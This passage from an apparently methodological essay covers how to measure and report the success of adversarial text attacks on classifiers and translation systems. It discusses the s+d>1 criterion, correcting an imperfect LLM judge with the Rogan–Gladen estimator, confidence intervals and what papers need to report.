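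A verified error rate looks low beside an attack success rate because its denominator includes every failed attempt. If each attempt had an independent 9.52% chance of producing a confirmed error, ten attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Both figures are correct, but the same model can look fairly robust or very fragile depending on which one is reported.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) use the same measure for a website where people try to fool models. They report validated error rates of 33.24% for entailment, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech, but warn that these rates may not be comparable across tasks because the models and the website's layout differ.

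The entailment figure is hard to reconcile with ANLI's verified error rate of 9.52%. Kiela and colleagues started from ANLI's three rounds, which contain 169,265 examples, and added about 1,000 for a total of 170,294. Even if every added example were a confirmed error, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The two papers must have counted errors or examples differently, although they give nearly the same definition. Publishing both counts with the percentage would have let readers find out which.

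### Weighing damage against change

A stricter requirement for attacks on translation systems is that they should damage the output more than they change the input. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a study of word-level attacks. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered input, from 0 to 1, and d the relative fall in the quality of the translation. The attack succeeds if

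**s + d > 1**

This condition is the same as d > 1 − s, where d is the measured damage to the translation and 1 − s is the change in the input. In one example, scrambling letters in three words of a French sentence left a similarity of 0.81 but reduced the translation to "de plus", a damage of 0.84. The two add up to 1.65, which is more than 1, so the attack succeeded. In another, the attack misspelled two words in the French for "It was in July 1969". The similarity was 0.54 and the damage was zero, so the attack failed.

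Both numbers came from an automatic score based on shared letter sequences, and the second result is questionable. The new translation had lost the month, and a French reader could easily have understood the misspelled sentence. Michel and colleagues also propose that humans rate similarity from 0 to 5, where 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural.

For a classifier, d is 1 if the prediction becomes wrong and 0 otherwise. Any rewrite that makes the prediction wrong would then succeed as long as its similarity is above zero, so Michel and colleagues say that the threshold has to be adapted. Raising it to 1.8, for example, would require a similarity above 0.8. The rule is then an ordinary similarity filter, and its cut-off has to be justified in the same way. The BODEGA score avoids the cut-off by multiplying its components.

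### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can check thousands of rewrites, but the share it accepts isn't the share that is valid. If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. Let θ be the true valid share, p the share the judge accepts, q₁ the share of valid rewrites it accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of invalid rewrites it rejects (its specificity). Then

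**p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)**

The first term is the valid rewrites that the judge accepts and the second is the invalid ones it accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

**θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

The entailment filter that Gong and colleagues tested accepted 72% of valid rewrites and rejected 76% of invalid ones. If it accepts 30% of an attack's successes, the estimated share of valid rewrites among them is (0.30 + 0.76 − 1) ÷ (0.76 + 0.72 − 1), or 12.5%. An attack with a raw success rate of 80% would then have a corrected rate of 10%, instead of the 24% obtained by treating every rewrite the filter accepts as valid and every one it rejects as invalid.

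Human annotators make mistakes too, and the earlier adjustment for their errors is the special case in which q₀ and q₁ are equal. SCPN's result on film reviews can be adjusted with an error rate borrowed from AdvGLUE, for which Wang and colleagues' annotators gave the gold label to 89% of ordinary sentences from the same collection. If Iyyer and colleagues' workers were equally accurate, about 85% of SCPN's successes kept their label instead of 77.1%, which raises the corrected success rate from 32% to 35%.

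Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Ignoring the small-sample adjustments, its half-width is

**1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

n is the number of rewrites that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid rewrites in the calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. Gong and colleagues' sample contained only 25 invalid rewrites. If the filter accepted 30% of 500 successes, the full formula would give an interval from 0% to about 39%, too wide to be of much use.

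A more accurate judge gives a much better estimate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge of rewrites had those error rates and accepted 30% of 500 successes, the corrected estimate would be 32%, with an interval from about 25% to 39%.

The divisor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, explains much of the difference. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. The divisor is 0.48 for the entailment filter and 0.84 for GPT-5.4. When it is zero, the judge accepts valid and invalid rewrites equally often, so no correction is possible.

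In one case described by Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration examples were enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That case is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of the texts, the same share it would accept if none were valid, so the estimate is 0% and the interval can't extend below it.

The judge may not improve the estimate at all. If people label 100 of the attack's own successes and accept 12.5%, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, which gives a far narrower interval than the entailment filter does. Lee and colleagues compared human labels alone with corrected judge verdicts, using the same number of human labels for each. On one benchmark of chatbot answers, human labels alone were more precise than the corrected verdicts of any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts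 to be more precise.

The correction remains unbiased when the share of valid rewrites differs between the calibration set and the attack's successes, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Adversarial text can easily break this condition, because an attack's invalid rewrites may already have passed a filter similar to the judge. Suppose the entailment filter rejects only 60% of an attack's invalid rewrites instead of 76%. If 12.5% of the attack's successes are valid, the filter accepts 44% of all successes, and a correction that still assumes the 76% rejection rate estimates that 42% are valid. The calibration set should therefore come from the successes of the attack under study.

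When the calibration set is a random sample of the attack's reported successes, prediction-powered inference is an alternative. Its simplest form takes the share of the calibration set that people accepted, adds the judge's acceptance rate on the remaining rewrites, and subtracts the judge's rate on the calibration set. If people accept 20 of 100 rewrites, and the judge accepts 35% of those 100 and 31% of the rest, the estimate is 20 + (31 − 35), or 16%. A refined version, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, multiplies the difference between the judge's two rates by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty.

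*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies LLM judges that check automated customer transactions. In one batch the judge reported no failures, and the study concludes that such a result can't bound the true failure rate without independent human data. Likewise, some of an attack's successes may be valid even if a judge accepts none of them.

The other limit is that the error rates and the rate to be corrected must refer to the same unit. A judge's error rates on single rewrites can correct the share of rewrites that are valid, but not the share of originals with at least one accepted rewrite.

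### What a paper needs to report

A reader can recompute a corrected rate only if the paper describes both the attack and the annotation. Iyyer and colleagues' paper contains about half the necessary information.

| Information | What it allows a reader to do | Iyyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites tried and successes found per original | Convert between rates for rewrites and for originals | Ten tried; successes per original missing |
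| Source of the annotated sample | Calculate the margin of error | 100 random successes per generator and task; number of originals missing |
| Wording of the question | Tell which condition people checked | Choose the label |
| Voting rule | Apply a stricter or looser rule | Missing |
| Answers about the originals | Separate the attack's effect from ordinary disagreement | Missing |
| Treatment of unclear texts | Recalculate with another treatment | Missing |

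The number of rewrites per original matters most when a paper compares attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing an attack allowed ten rewrites per original with an attack allowed one has the same flaw, and a larger sample would not fix it. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the judge's verdict from the true criterion for success. In an attack study, that means stating what condition a valid rewrite must meet before describing who or what checked it.

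Publishing each annotator's answer, with an identifier for the original text, would cover several rows of the table. Readers could then try other voting rules and resample by original text. They would also need the number of successes that each automatic filter removed.

The essential numbers fit in a few sentences, as this invented example shows. An attack tries ten rewrites of each of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and succeeds on 400. The researchers draw 150 of those 400 reviews at random, and five people label every successful rewrite of each, with "cannot tell" as an option. A rewrite counts as valid if at least four of the five choose the gold label. Of the 150 reviews, 90 have at least one valid successful rewrite, 20 have none but have at least one with no agreed label, and in the other 40, every successful rewrite reversed the label.

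The corrected success rate is 400/1,000 × 90/150, or 24%, with a range of 21% to 27%. Dropping the 20 unclear reviews gives 400/1,000 × 90/130, or 28%, and counting them as valid gives 29%. If the same five people also labelled the 150 originals and failed to agree on the gold label for 15 of them, some of the unclear cases may have been unclear before the attack.
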